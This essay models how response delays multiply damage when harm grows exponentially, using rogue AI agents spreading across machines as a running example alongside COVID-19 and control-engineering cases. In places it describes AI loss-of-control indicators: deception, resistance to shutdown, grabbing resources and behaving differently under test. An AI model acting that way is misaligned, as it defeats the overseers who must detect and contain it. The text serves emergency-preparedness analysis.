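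Averaging the possible lags before calculating damage understates the expected damage. Suppose damage doubles every three days and the lag is equally likely to be 7 or 21 days. The average lag of 14 days multiplies damage by about 25. But a 7-day lag multiplies it by about 5 and a 21-day lag by 128, so the average multiplier is about 67. The modeler should also check whether delays in different stages tend to occur together, since an unfamiliar incident is likely to slow both recognition and decision.

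### Why people decide late

People tend to underestimate exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked participants to extend exponential series shown as numbers or graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below 10% of the correct value. The error was larger for faster growth, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the answers.

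In the running example, a manager on day 9 has seen the count go from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. If she assumes that the latest increase of 40 machines will repeat every three days, she will expect 360 machines on day 30, when the actual number will be 10,240. Because her forecast is so low, she will think that waiting a few more days for data will add little damage.

Later experiments found the same bias during COVID-19 but were more successful at reducing it. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans tended to think of the spread of the virus as linear. Instructions to avoid this error raised their estimates and their support for social distancing. Schonger and Sele (2020) found that people made smaller errors when they heard about doubling times instead of growth rates. When asked how much time a measure would gain, the median participant answered correctly. An incident report should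 therefore probably use "doubles every 3 days" rather than "grows 26% a day". These experiments help explain the delay in ordering a shutdown, but none measured how long officials take to do so.

False alarms give people a better reason to wait. A team that has answered dozens of them will sensibly check the next one before shutting down something customers need, but it can prepare while it checks. Suppose early preparation costs $20,000 and is wasted if the alarm is false. If the alarm is real, preparing early saves three days and, in the example above, 640 machines. At $1,000 a machine, that is worth $640,000, so early preparation pays off if more than one alarm in 32 is real. The shutdown may need much stronger evidence, because a needless one can do serious harm.

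Unclear authority adds to the delay. The essay *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) finds that the US government's AI Action Plan leaves questions about authority open. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Listing them does not settle who may switch off which system.

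Chatham House suggests protocols that international institutions can activate without waiting for states to agree. Its example is the Financial Stability Board, which could extend its existing arrangements for crisis coordination to financial shocks involving AI. Some of the argument would then take place before a crisis, when delay does little harm.

### Readiness and warning levels

In their RAND report on emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues find gaps at several stages. Governments and companies have no common framework for analysing loss of control and don't agree on the best warning signs. Detection relies mainly on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Openly available models are even harder to monitor because anyone can modify and run them without oversight.

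The most important gap for the decision stage is the lack of a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, the damage grows while people argue about whether they face an emergency. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory incident reporting.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has proposed a scale that could supply such thresholds. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They look for seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and define six warning levels:

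| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Similar incidents across different deployments, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control measures have failed and harm is occurring at scale |

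IST also ran two tabletop exercises that included elements of a loss-of-control incident and revealed a gap in how people understood the consequences. A shared scale could help engineers and officials recognize an incident sooner by giving them the same words for what they see.

The scale would work less well as an alarm for fast-growing damage. If one incident counts as isolated and 1,000 as widespread, damage that doubles every 3 days moves from level 2 to level 4 in about 30 days. A committee that met once a month could miss level 3 entirely. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which suits such a scale, but they acknowledge that at the highest levels there may be too little time between detection and intervention to contain the system. An organisation using the scale as a trigger could add a rule about speed, such as raising the rating one level immediately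 if the incident count doubles twice in a week. It would also have to name the person who acts at each level.

### When restoration becomes part of the lag

When restoration follows containment, it adds a cost for each day without the service. In the simplest case,

total cost = c × D0 × 2^(L/T) + s × R

where c is the cost per compromised machine, s is the daily cost of lost service, and R is the number of days from containment to restoration. With 1,280 machines at $1,000 each, the damage before containment costs $1.28 million. If the lost service costs $20,000 a day for 90 days, restoration adds $1.8 million. Restoration is the larger bill, but containing the damage a day earlier saves about $264,000, while restoring the service a day earlier saves $20,000.

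Gruetzemacher makes a similar division. He classes containment and threat neutralization as response, and preparing infrastructure and institutions as resilience. The division does not hold in two situations.

Sometimes containing the harm requires skills that people have lost. If an AI system controls a city's pumps and valves, operators may have to run them by hand before they can safely cut the system off. In other cases, people are afraid to switch the system off. A hospital, for example, might leave a compromised system running until it has enough staff to care for patients without it.

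In both situations, people have to rebuild some capacity before they can act. If t_H is the time from recognition until enough people are ready, and responders finish their other preparations in the meantime, the lag becomes

L = t_det + t_rec + max(t_dec, t_H) + t_exec + t_eff

The other terms are the times for detection, recognition, decision, execution of the order, and effect. With the earlier figures and t_H = 90 days, L is 104 days. Ten machines would become about 270 billion, far more than exist, so the damage would reach its ceiling before people were ready.

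A partial shutdown may help less than it seems to. If an organisation removes half the agents and the rest keep multiplying at the same rate, it gains one doubling time, which is three days.

### How fast people can rebuild capacity

Let H(t) be the number of people who can do the work that the AI system did. At first H(t) stays flat, because the first trainees need a full course before they are any use. After that, the number of instructors limits how quickly it can rise. If H0 qualified people start teaching, each of them trains m people per course, a course lasts C days, and all the graduates go on to teach, then

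H(t) = H0 × (1 + m)^n

where n is the number of courses completed by day t. With 90-day courses and four trainees per instructor, the workforce becomes five times as large every 90 days. Its average doubling time is 90 × ln 2 / ln 5, or about 39 days, during which damage with a 3-day doubling time would double 13 times.

The average hides the wait at the start. Ten instructors don't become 20 people on day 39. They are still ten people on day 89 and become 50 on day 90. Suppose the organisation needs 1,000 people:

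| Day | 10 instructors | 7 instructors | 1 instructor | 10 instructors, and 20% of all qualified people leave after each course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 10 |
| 90 | 50 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| 180 | 250 | 175 | 25 | 160 |
| 270 | 1,250 | 875 | 125 | 640 |
| 360 | 6,250 | 4,375 | 625 | 2,560 |

Losing three of the ten instructors before the crisis postpones the target by one course, from day 270 to day 360. Losing two would not postpone it, since eight instructors produce exactly 1,000 people by day 270. With one instructor left, the organisation reaches the target on day 450. With none, H(t) stays at zero until someone brings a specialist out of retirement or works out the job again from documents, and the model needs a separate estimate of that delay.

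Continuing departures also slow the workforce's growth. If 20% of qualified people leave after each course, the doubling time rises from 39 to 45 days, and if 80% leave, the workforce never grows.

These figures are generous, because people who teach full time are not doing the work. If half of each class teaches and the other half goes to work, the ten instructors produce 260 workers by day 270 and 800 by day 360, but don't reach 1,000 until day 450. New graduates may also be poor teachers, and the organisation may run out of recruits or training equipment.

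If each instructor taught nine trainees instead of four, the group would grow from ten instructors to 1,000 people by day 180, though nobody new would be ready before day 90.

In this model, only standby capacity removes the first 90 days. An organisation that keeps 200 qualified people can reach 1,000 after one course. If it could run its essential services with those 200, t_H would be zero, and it could switch the AI system off without waiting for anyone to finish training.

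## Computing what a delay costs under exponential growth

### The latest safe moment

A planner who can say how much damage would be intolerable can work out when growth has to stop. Call that limit Dmax. Damage that starts at D0 and doubles every T days reaches it at the time t* for which

D0 × 2^(t*/T) = Dmax

Dividing by D0 and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

t* = T × log2(Dmax/D0)

With 10 compromised machines at the start, a 3-day doubling time and a limit of 1,000 machines, t* is 3 × log2(100), or about 20 days. Raising the limit to 10,000 machines increases t* to about 30 days. A tenfold increase in the limit always adds log2(10), or about 3.3, doubling times. Pellis and colleagues made the same point about hospitals in early 2020, when COVID-19 cases in Europe were doubling about every three days. Doubling a hospital's capacity would have taken an immense effort and delayed its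 overflow by about three days.

D0 may be unknown, but the formula works from any later count. If investigators find 250 machines today and the limit is 1,000, two doublings, or six days, remain. If they have found only half of the compromised machines, three days remain. An error in the doubling time T instead scales the whole result. If damage doubles every 2 days instead of 3, the original estimate of 20 days falls to 13.

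The deadline t* is for growth to stop, so the alarm has to come earlier. In the five-stage example above, the stages after detection take 12 days, or four doublings. To stay under 1,000 machines, the organisation has to detect the problem at one sixteenth of that number, about 62. In general,

D_alarm = Dmax × 2^(−L_rest/T)

where L_rest is the time from the alarm to the end of growth.

Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, made a similar calculation for intensive care beds. Active cases kept rising after the authorities imposed a lockdown, and peaked at about 8 times their level on the day of the decision in Italy and 10 times in France. Part of the rise came from delays in test reports and part from the month or so that patients stayed ill. About 4% of active cases in Italy needed intensive care, so a country with 4,000 beds (an invented figure) could cope with 100,000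 active cases. If cases would still rise eightfold after the decision, the country would have to act at 12,500, though a minister might think it safe to wait for 50,000. Casella expected politicians without training in modeling to discover this factor too late.

### Slowing everything or clearing cases one by one

Whether a late response can still work depends on what kind of response it is. A network shutdown that blocks the routes by which agents spread lowers the growth rate for all of them at once. If it lowers the rate by u,

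dD/dt = (r − u) × D

Damage shrinks whenever u is greater than r, whatever the value of D. A shutdown on day 30 doesn't have to be stronger than one on day 7 to make damage shrink, but it leaves far more damage behind.

A team that cleans compromised systems one at a time faces a different equation. If there are H responders and each clears c systems a day,

dD/dt = rD − cH

The first term grows with the damage, while the second stays the same until more people arrive. The team makes headway only if cH exceeds rD when it starts work, so it needs

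H > rD/c

In one example, 100 systems are compromised, the doubling time is 3 days, and each responder clears 2 systems a day. The growth rate r is about 0.231 per day.

| Team starts on | Compromised systems | New ones per day | Responders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100 | 23 | 12 |
| Day 7 | about 500 | 116 | about 58 |
| Day 14 | about 2,540 | 587 | about 290 |
| Day 30 | 102,400 | about 23,700 | about 11,800 |

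Each day of delay raises the number needed by 26%. Solving the condition for time gives a deadline for a team of a given size:

t_H = T × log2(cH/(rD0))

A team of 1,000 has to start within about 19 days and a team of 10,000 within about 29. Better tools also extend the deadline only logarithmically. Software that let each responder clear 200 systems a day instead of 2 would add only 20 days to either deadline.

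These are minimum numbers, and a team close to the minimum has a hard time. If H stays constant, the solution of the equation is

D(t) = cH/r + (D1 − cH/r) × e^(rt)

where D1 is the damage when the team starts and t counts from that moment. If D1 is below cH/r, the second term is negative and grows until the damage reaches zero, which happens after

t = (1/r) × ln[(cH/r) / (cH/r − D1)]

With 100 systems on day 0, 12 responders need about 14 days and clear about 340 systems, because about 240 new ones appear while they work. Twenty-four responders finish in under 3 days and clear about 136, so doubling the team cuts total labour by 60%. Eleven responders never finish. Their backlog after two weeks is about 217 systems, which may look small enough for one or two more people to clear, but after 30 days it is about 5,000.

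A manager can also request too few responders if she doesn't account for the time they take to arrive. Suppose she counts 2,540 systems on day 14, calculates that she needs 294 responders, and waits three days for them. By then there are about 5,080 systems, too many for 294 people to keep up with. She should have asked for about 590, based on the damage expected when they arrived.

The two kinds of response work well together. If restrictions on the network stretch the doubling time from 3 days to 12, r falls to a quarter of its value, and so does the number of responders needed. On day 14, that means about 73 responders instead of about 290. Slowing the growth is therefore often the better use of a small team's first hours, even if the restrictions fall well short of stopping it.

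Responders who clear systems one by one remove a smaller fraction of the population as it grows, whereas Crawley and Tanaka's equation assumes a constant fraction. Twelve responders remove 24% of 100 systems per day but less than 1% of 2,540. The threshold at D = cH/r therefore resembles the one in an Allee effect, but it comes from a shortage of defenders rather than from cooperation among the agents.

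The most important factor is whether the response scales with the damage, and this varies among both human and automatic responses. A program on every machine that removes intruders at a steady rate does scale, while a central program that scans 10,000 machines a day does not, even though it works much faster than people.

The first kind may not be available when people need it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest AI systems run across many computers and have no single off switch. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defense that detect suspicious behavior, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. OpenAI says it aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures could reduce the decision stage to almost no time,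 but they would work only on systems that OpenAI controls.

### When the response is already at full strength

Control engineers know the threshold cH/r in a more general form. In an unstable system, a small deviation grows by itself. In *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) explains that a controller of limited strength can steady such a system only near its target. If the deviation becomes large enough, its growth exceeds the strongest correction available, and the controller can no longer stop it.

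Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. At low power, more steam strengthened the reactor's nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. When the operators began a test that cut the steam supply to a turbine, steam built up in the reactor. The automatic controller inserted all three available banks of control rods at top speed, but this was too little and too slow. Stein's estimate of the growth rate implies that power was doubling in less than half a second. Power reached perhaps 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

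The operators had earlier disabled the circuits that would have shut the reactor down automatically. Stein argues that if those circuits had been working, they could still have saved the plant quite late in the sequence of events. A strong shutdown would have succeeded shortly before the point when the ordinary controls, working at their limit, could not.

### Waiting for newly trained responders

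A growing workforce can help only if it grows quickly enough. Suppose for the moment that training adds people smoothly, so that H(t) = H0 × e^(ht), where h is the workforce's growth rate. Damage then follows

dD/dt = rD − cH0 × e^(ht)

To solve this, try a solution in which damage grows at the same rate as the workforce, D = A × e^(ht). Substituting it gives hA = rA − cH0, so A = cH0/(r − h). Adding the part that grows at rate r, and choosing its size so that damage starts at D0, gives

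D(t) = A × e^(ht) + (D0 − A) × e^(rt)

When r is greater than h, the second term eventually dominates. Damage falls to zero if D0 is less than A and grows without end if D0 is greater. The workforce can therefore win only if

H0 > (r − h) × D0/c

Training lowers the number of people needed at the start from rD0/c to (r − h)D0/c. If the organisation starts with fewer than that, it can never catch up, however long the training continues.

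The training program in the previous section, with 90-day courses and four trainees per instructor, doubles the workforce about every 39 days, so h is about 0.018 per day. If damage doubles every 3 days, this workforce growth reduces the number of responders needed at the start by only 8%. With 100 compromised systems, the organisation needs 11 instead of 12.

Even this small benefit disappears in practice, because no trainee graduates before day 90. By then the damage would have doubled 30 times, and matching it would take about 12 billion responders, more than the number of people alive. The growth would run out of machines long before that, so only people who are ready at the start can help against damage this fast.

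Slow damage is another matter. Suppose 10,000 systems are compromised and the number doubles every 60 days. Clearing them at once would take 58 responders, and the organisation has 10. If each responder keeps clearing 2 systems a day while also teaching, a generous assumption, the damage develops like this:

| Day | Responders from that day | Compromised systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10,000 |
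| 90 | 50 | about 25,000 |
| 180 | 250 | about 55,000 |
| 270 | 1,250 | about 77,000 |
| 308 | 1,250 | 0 |

The organisation brings the damage under control after ten months, but damage first rises to almost eight times its starting level. With 58 responders on standby, damage would have started to fall on the first day. Comparing growth rates therefore shows only whether a workforce can catch up. A planner has to solve the equation to find out how much damage occurs in the meantime.

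### Correcting course on old information

Some organisations can't shut down completely, so they will try to hold the damage at a tolerable level. They tighten restrictions or send more people when damage rises, and ease off when it falls. Engineers call this feedback control, and when growth is exponential, it works only if the response lag stays below a strict limit.

Let x be the difference between the actual damage and the level the organisation wants to maintain. The organisation clears just enough cases to hold that level steady, and for every system above it in the latest report, it clears k more per day. For every system below it, it clears k fewer. But the report is τ days old by the time the response takes effect. Then

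dx/dt = r × x(t) − k × x(t − τ)

Without a delay, any k greater than r makes the difference shrink. With a delay, no choice of k works unless

rτ < 1

Since r = ln 2/T, the delay must be shorter than T/ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. In the running example, collecting the figures, deciding and acting must together take less than 4.3 days.

The proof looks at the border between swings that die away and swings that get larger. There, x oscillates steadily, as in x = cos(ωt), where ω is the speed of the oscillation. Substituting this into the equation and expanding the delayed term gives

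−ω sin(ωt) = r cos(ωt) − k cos(ωτ) cos(ωt) − k sin(ωτ) sin(ωt)

The equation can hold at all times only if the cosine terms match and the sine terms match:

r = k cos(ωτ) and ω = k sin(ωτ)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/r. With θ = ωτ, this becomes rτ = θ/tan θ. At the shortest delay that causes steady swings, θ lies between 0 and a quarter turn, where tan θ is greater than θ. So rτ is less than 1, which means this delay is shorter than 1/r for any k.

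The two matching conditions also show how much delay a particular k can tolerate:

τ_max = arccos(r/k) / √(k² − r²)

| Strength of correction | Longest tolerable delay when damage doubles every 3 days |
|---|---|
| k = 1.1r | 4.1 days |
| k = 1.5r | 3.3 days |
| k = 2r | 2.6 days |
| k = 5r | 1.2 days |

Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* that the tolerable delay always falls as the correction gets stronger, from 1/r toward zero. A strong correction tolerates less delay because it keeps responding to an excess that earlier orders have already removed. It pushes the damage below the target, reacts too late to that as well, and lets the damage rebound further than before. A weak correction causes smaller swings but barely outpaces the growth. With k = 1.1r, halving a deviation would take 30 days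 even with no delay.

Stein compares this kind of problem to balancing a stick on one's hand. A short stick falls faster than a long one, but the person's reactions stay the same, so the task quickly becomes very hard with sticks shorter than about a foot and a half. His rule of thumb for unstable aircraft is that the control system should respond reliably to changes about ten times as fast as the aircraft's rate of divergence. The ratio for the experimental X-29 was under seven. Several design teams failed to find a controller that met the usual safety margins, and the aircraft flew only because it was exempted from them.

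The condition rτ < 1 is also the best case, since it assumes that everyone knows exactly how strong each measure is. With a reasonable margin for error in that knowledge, Casella got a much lower limit on the delay, 0.225 doubling times, or about 16 hours for damage that doubles every 3 days. In the four COVID-19 outbreaks he studied, in China, Italy, France and the UK, cases doubled every 4.3 to 5.8 days just before lockdown, and test reports lagged infections by 9 to 12 days, so each country's reporting delay alone was longer than the 1.44 doubling times that rτ < 1 allows.

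Casella concluded that a policy of letting the virus spread at a controlled pace, as the UK government intended until mid-March 2020, could be managed reliably only if each infected person infected fewer than about 1.1 others. Without restrictions, each infected person infected close to 4. Halving the delay would raise the limit only to 1.2. He added that no theorem proves that every possible feedback policy has the same limits as the type he analysed.

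The simple rule above multiplies one old measurement by k. A rule that also uses the history of earlier measurements and corrections can tolerate a longer delay. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, report a known result for linear controllers that have to work at every delay from zero up to some maximum. For a system with a single growth rate r, the maximum is 2/r. That is 2.9 doubling times, or 8.7 days in the running example, which is twice the limit for the simple rule.

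Prediction can remove it if the delay is known. Kunisch and Rodrigues base each correction on a forecast of the damage at the moment when the correction will take effect. For a single growing quantity, the forecast has two parts:

x(t + τ) = e^(rτ) × x(t) + the effect of corrections already ordered but not yet felt

The second part prevents the organisation from responding to the same excess twice. If the forecast is right, the correction is the right size when it takes effect, and the equation becomes dx/dt = (r − k)x, as if there were no delay. Any k greater than r then makes x shrink.

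Forecasting across the delay multiplies any error in the current count by e^(rτ), which equals 2^(τ/T). With a delay τ of 14 days and a doubling time T of 3 days, missing 10 machines today makes the forecast too low by about 250. An error in the growth rate is just as harmful. If damage doubles every 2.5 days instead of every 3, 10 machines become about 485 in two weeks instead of 254. Prediction therefore helps most when the delay is only a little too long for ordinary feedback, and it is a poor substitute for newer data once the delay spans four or five doublings.

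The limit doesn't apply to a one-off shutdown, because a shutdown doesn't need continuous adjustment. The organisation imposes a measure strong enough to make the growth rate negative and leaves it in place. Old information delays the start, which multiplies the damage as usual, but it can't cause the swings. The same is true of a clearing effort that aims to leave no rogue agents instead of a tolerable number, because overshooting that target is harmless.

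A shutdown may still be too weak, and the only sure way to avoid that is to make it much stronger than seems necessary. By Casella's estimate, each infected person still infected about 0.97 others under the UK's lockdown, so new cases levelled off instead of falling quickly. Managers may also lift a shutdown too soon or replace it with something else, because the reported figures keep rising for τ days after the real ones have started to fall. Before ordering a shutdown, they should calculate how long the reported figures will keep rising if it is working.

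### Why an average lag understates the damage

The previous section showed that a lag of either 7 or 21 days does more damage on average than a certain lag of 14. A planner who knows only the mean and the spread can still put a number on the difference. Suppose the lag L follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation σ. The average of the delay multiplier, e^(rL), weights each possible value by the probability of that lag. The combined exponent is

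rL − (L − m)²/(2σ²)

Completing the square turns it into

rm + r²σ²/2 − (L − m − rσ²)²/(2σ²)

The last term describes another bell curve with the same width, and its total probability is 1. What remains is

average multiplier = e^(rm) × e^(r²σ²/2)

The first factor is the damage multiplier for a lag of exactly m days. The second is the additional multiplier from uncertainty about the lag. If the lag has a mean of 14 days and a standard deviation of 5, and damage doubles every 3 days, the first factor is about 25 and the second about 1.95. Expected damage is then nearly twice what a lag of exactly 14 days would cause, and equal to the damage from a lag of exactly 16.9 days.

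The new bell curve is centered at m + rσ², which is 19.8 days. Most of the expected damage therefore comes from responses that take around 20 days, although half of all responses take less than 14. An organisation that reviews its typical incidents will see little of the damage it should worry about. The distribution of response times also gives about a 12% chance that growth continues past day 20, the latest safe moment calculated earlier for a hundredfold rise.

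Making response lags more consistent can reduce expected damage as much as making them shorter. If better cover at weekends and holidays cut the standard deviation of the lag from 5 days to 2 without changing the mean, expected damage would fall by 43%. To achieve the same reduction by responding faster, the average lag would have to fall by almost two and a half days.

The bell curve is probably too kind, because real delays tend to have a long tail. An approval can take three weeks longer than expected but not three weeks less. A gamma distribution, a common model for waiting times, has such a tail. With the same mean and standard deviation, its average multiplier is

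(1 − rσ²/m)^(−m²/σ²)

This comes to about 65, more than two and a half times the multiplier for a lag of exactly 14 days. If the standard deviation rises to about 7.8 days, the first bracket reaches zero and the average becomes infinite. Very long lags are rare, but the damage they do grows faster than their probability falls. A ceiling on damage keeps the real average finite, but it then depends mainly on that ceiling and on the worst delays, which the planner knows least about.

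### When a fixed standard expires

A response time that is adequate today may be too slow later, even if the organisation always meets it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) uses an economic model to examine this problem for an agreement between two rival countries to pause frontier AI development. In the model, one country may secretly resume work and overtake the other, so the time available to respond is the time the violator would need to catch up.

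In Gan's main example the follower is six months behind when both countries stop. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at once, because it makes most of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, and this source dries up as the gap closes. If G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month, then dG/dt = −a − δG. With a constant, the gap reaches zero after

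(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

But *a* changes during a pause. Both countries keep installing computers, and in the model, computing power doubles every six months. A secret program that begins later starts with more computing power and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
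| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

Suppose the agreement requires each country to detect cheating within a year. That is just about adequate at the start. But if the follower begins a secret program in month 12 and inspectors find it ten months later, they have met the standard even though the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the discovery. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time, an earlier scheduled restart, or additional safeguards.

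Tightening the standard costs money. In the model, inspectors make discoveries at random at an average rate of m per month, so they have a probability of 1 − e^(−mw) of finding a secret program within w months. To keep that probability constant as w falls, m must rise. The rate needed to make cheating unprofitable roughly doubles, from 0.032 discoveries per month at the start to 0.067 at month 24. With the payoffs Gan chose, after month 18.9 monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. That point comes at month 10.9 if restarting development takes two months, and at month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.

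Making cheating unprofitable is also a much weaker aim than stopping it. At the minimum rate, inspectors would catch only about 32% of secret programs in time. Catching 90% would require one discovery every 5.2 months on average at the start and every 2.5 months by month 24.

Gan presents the numbers as a scenario. Several inputs come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the countries' payoffs are assumed. The model treats being overtaken as the decisive loss. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final capability milestone first after restarting. Other assumptions would change the dates a great deal. The shrinking catch-up time depends less on those assumptions, since it follows from computing power growing while the gap stays fixed.

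A fixed deadline for containing rogue agents can also become too late if the agents start spreading faster. If the number of compromised machines starts at 10 and doubles every 3 days, and the limit is 1,000, a rule that requires containment within 14 days leaves about six days to spare. If later agents double every 1.5 days, they reach the limit on day 10, and a team that contains them on day 14 has followed the rule, but about 6,450 machines have been compromised. A deadline of, say, five doubling times after the first compromise would have required containment by day 7.5.

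## Testing the result against growth that slows or stops

If damage doubles every 3 days and the response takes 90 days, the delay multiplier is 2^30, or about a billion. Ten compromised machines would become more than ten billion, more than one for every person alive. Something would have slowed the growth long before then, so the exponential formula is wrong for very long lags. A modeler needs to know at what lag it becomes inaccurate and how much the error matters.

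### Growth with a ceiling

The usual correction is the logistic equation, which multiplies exponential growth by the share of the ceiling that is still free:

dD/dt = rD × (1 − D/K)

The ceiling K is the most damage that can occur, for example the number of vulnerable machines. While D is small compared with K, the bracketed term is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When D reaches half of K, an agent that picks its targets at random wastes, on average, half its attacks on machines that other agents already hold, so each agent adds new machines at half the original rate.

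Separating the variables and integrating gives

ln[D/(K − D)] = rt + constant

The ratio of compromised machines to untouched ones therefore doubles every T days throughout, even when the count itself has almost stopped growing. Solving for D gives

D(t) = K / [1 + (K/D0 − 1) × e^(−rt)]

The response window W is the time exponential growth would need to reach the ceiling:

W = T × log2(K/D0)

If one of 1,000 vulnerable machines is compromised at the start and the doubling time is 3 days, W is about 30 days. The ratio of compromised to untouched machines starts at 1 to 999 and reaches roughly 1 to 1 after ten doublings. So W is also the midpoint of the logistic curve, when damage is half the ceiling. This holds whenever K is much larger than D0.

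Comparing the lag L with W shows whether the ceiling matters. If L is at least 3.3 doubling times shorter than W, the exponential formula overstates the damage by no more than about 10%. In the example, this is true for every lag up to 20 days. The formula gives about twice the logistic figure at 30 days and about a million times the logistic figure at 90 days.

Even a large error in K has little effect on this comparison. A tenfold error moves W by only ten days, for the same reason that a tenfold higher damage limit moved the latest safe moment by ten days.

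### Where a day of delay costs most

| Growth stops on day | Compromised machines | Added by one more day | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 1.3 | 26% |
| 20 | 92 | 21 | 23% |
| 30 | 506 | 57 | 11% |
| 45 | 970 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 60 | 999 | 0.2 | 0.02% |

A day of delay adds the most machines at the midpoint, where the logistic equation gives a growth rate of rK/4, or about 58 machines a day. Delay adds far fewer well before the midpoint, when there are few agents to add machines, and well after it, when few machines are left to add.

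This makes it hard for a slow organisation to judge the value of speed. An organisation that needs 60 days to respond would save only 9 machines by cutting its lag to 50 days, 87 by cutting it to 40, and more than 900 by cutting it to 20. A manager who cut the lag to 50 days and measured the benefit might conclude that speed doesn't matter. If an organisation can't realistically get its lag below W, it may do better to spend the money on limiting the harm from each compromised machine, or on faster restoration.

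The ceiling also reverses the earlier result about uncertain lags. Under exponential growth, a varying lag leads to more damage on average than a fixed lag with the same mean. With the ceiling, a lag equally likely to be 20 or 60 days leads to an average of about 546 machines, while a fixed lag of 40 days leads to 912. Once the typical lag is longer than the window, occasional fast responses reduce average damage more than consistent timing does.

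All these figures are counts of machines. If each compromised machine costs its owner $100 a day, delaying the response from day 60 to day 61 adds almost no machines but still costs about $100,000.

### Growth that slows without a ceiling

Growth can slow long before anything runs out. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*, describe such outbreaks with one extra parameter:

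dC/dt = rC^p

C is the cumulative number of cases, and p is a number from 0 to 1 called the deceleration of growth parameter. The equation gives exponential growth when p is 1 and a constant number of new cases per day when p is 0. In between, new cases per day rise with the total, but less than proportionally. If p is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in the total raises new cases per day only tenfold. A patch that spreads only at its edge behaves this way, because its perimeter grows with the square root of its area.

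Dividing by C^p and integrating gives the solution for p below 1:

C(t) = [r(1 − p)t + C0^(1−p)]^(1/(1−p))

The doubling time now gets longer as the outbreak grows. With r = 0.231 and p = 0.5, the count takes 3.6 days to go from 1 to 2 and 36 days to go from 100 to 200.

The next table compares five curves with different growth laws. Each starts with one compromised machine and r = 0.231, and the number of compromised machines initially grows at almost the same rate in all five.

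| Growth law | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (p = 1) | 5 | 1,024 | about 1 billion |
| Generalized, p = 0.96 | 5 | about 450 | about 3.7 million |
| Logistic, K = 1,000 | 5 | 506 | 1,000 |
| Generalized, p = 0.5 | 3 | 20 | 130 |
| Linear (p = 0) | 3 | 8 | 22 |

The growth law has little effect on the damage from a 7-day lag, but at 90 days it matters more than any other factor. Lowering p from 1 (exponential growth) to 0.96 reduces the damage from a 90-day lag almost 290-fold. The growth law also changes how much a faster response helps. Cutting the lag from 14 days to 7 reduces the damage fivefold under exponential growth, but only about twofold if p is 0.5.

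Viboud and colleagues fitted the equation to 20 outbreaks and found an average p of 0.61, though most estimates were very uncertain. The 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco came close to exponential growth, with a p of 0.98. At the other extreme, the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Bomi, Liberia, had a p of 0.14. Slower-than-exponential growth was common, especially for diseases that don't spread through the air. An infected person who can pass a disease only to close contacts soon runs out of people to infect, even in a country of millions.

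An AI agent that attacks random internet addresses resembles an airborne disease, so its p would probably be near 1. One that spreads through passwords it finds on machines it controls is more like a disease of close contact, because many of those passwords open machines that other agents have already reached. A modeler who doesn't know how the agents spread should run both cases.

A growth law can also combine the two kinds of slowdown. *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* uses rC^p(1 − C/K), in which growth is slower than exponential from the start and has a ceiling. The final size this model gives is still sensitive to small changes in p.

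### Why early counts cannot identify the growth law

After 14 days in the running example, exponential growth produces 25.4 compromised machines, while logistic growth produces 24.8 with a ceiling of 1,000 and 25.4 with a ceiling of a million. Overlooking a single machine causes a larger error than the difference between these curves. The ceiling slows growth by the fraction D/K, which is only 2.5% when 25 of 1,000 machines are compromised, and nobody can measure a growth rate that precisely from two dozen cases.

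The same problem arises with p. In *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, Chowell and Viboud (2016) simulated outbreaks with p = 0.96 and r = 0.4 per day, starting from one case. They fitted an exponential curve to the first 15 days and used it to forecast the next 15, but the forecasts soon diverged from the simulated outbreaks. Without the random variation in their simulations, the generalized equation gives about 217 cases on day 15 and 18,000 on day 30. An exponential curve through the starting point and the day-15 count reaches almost 47,000 by then.

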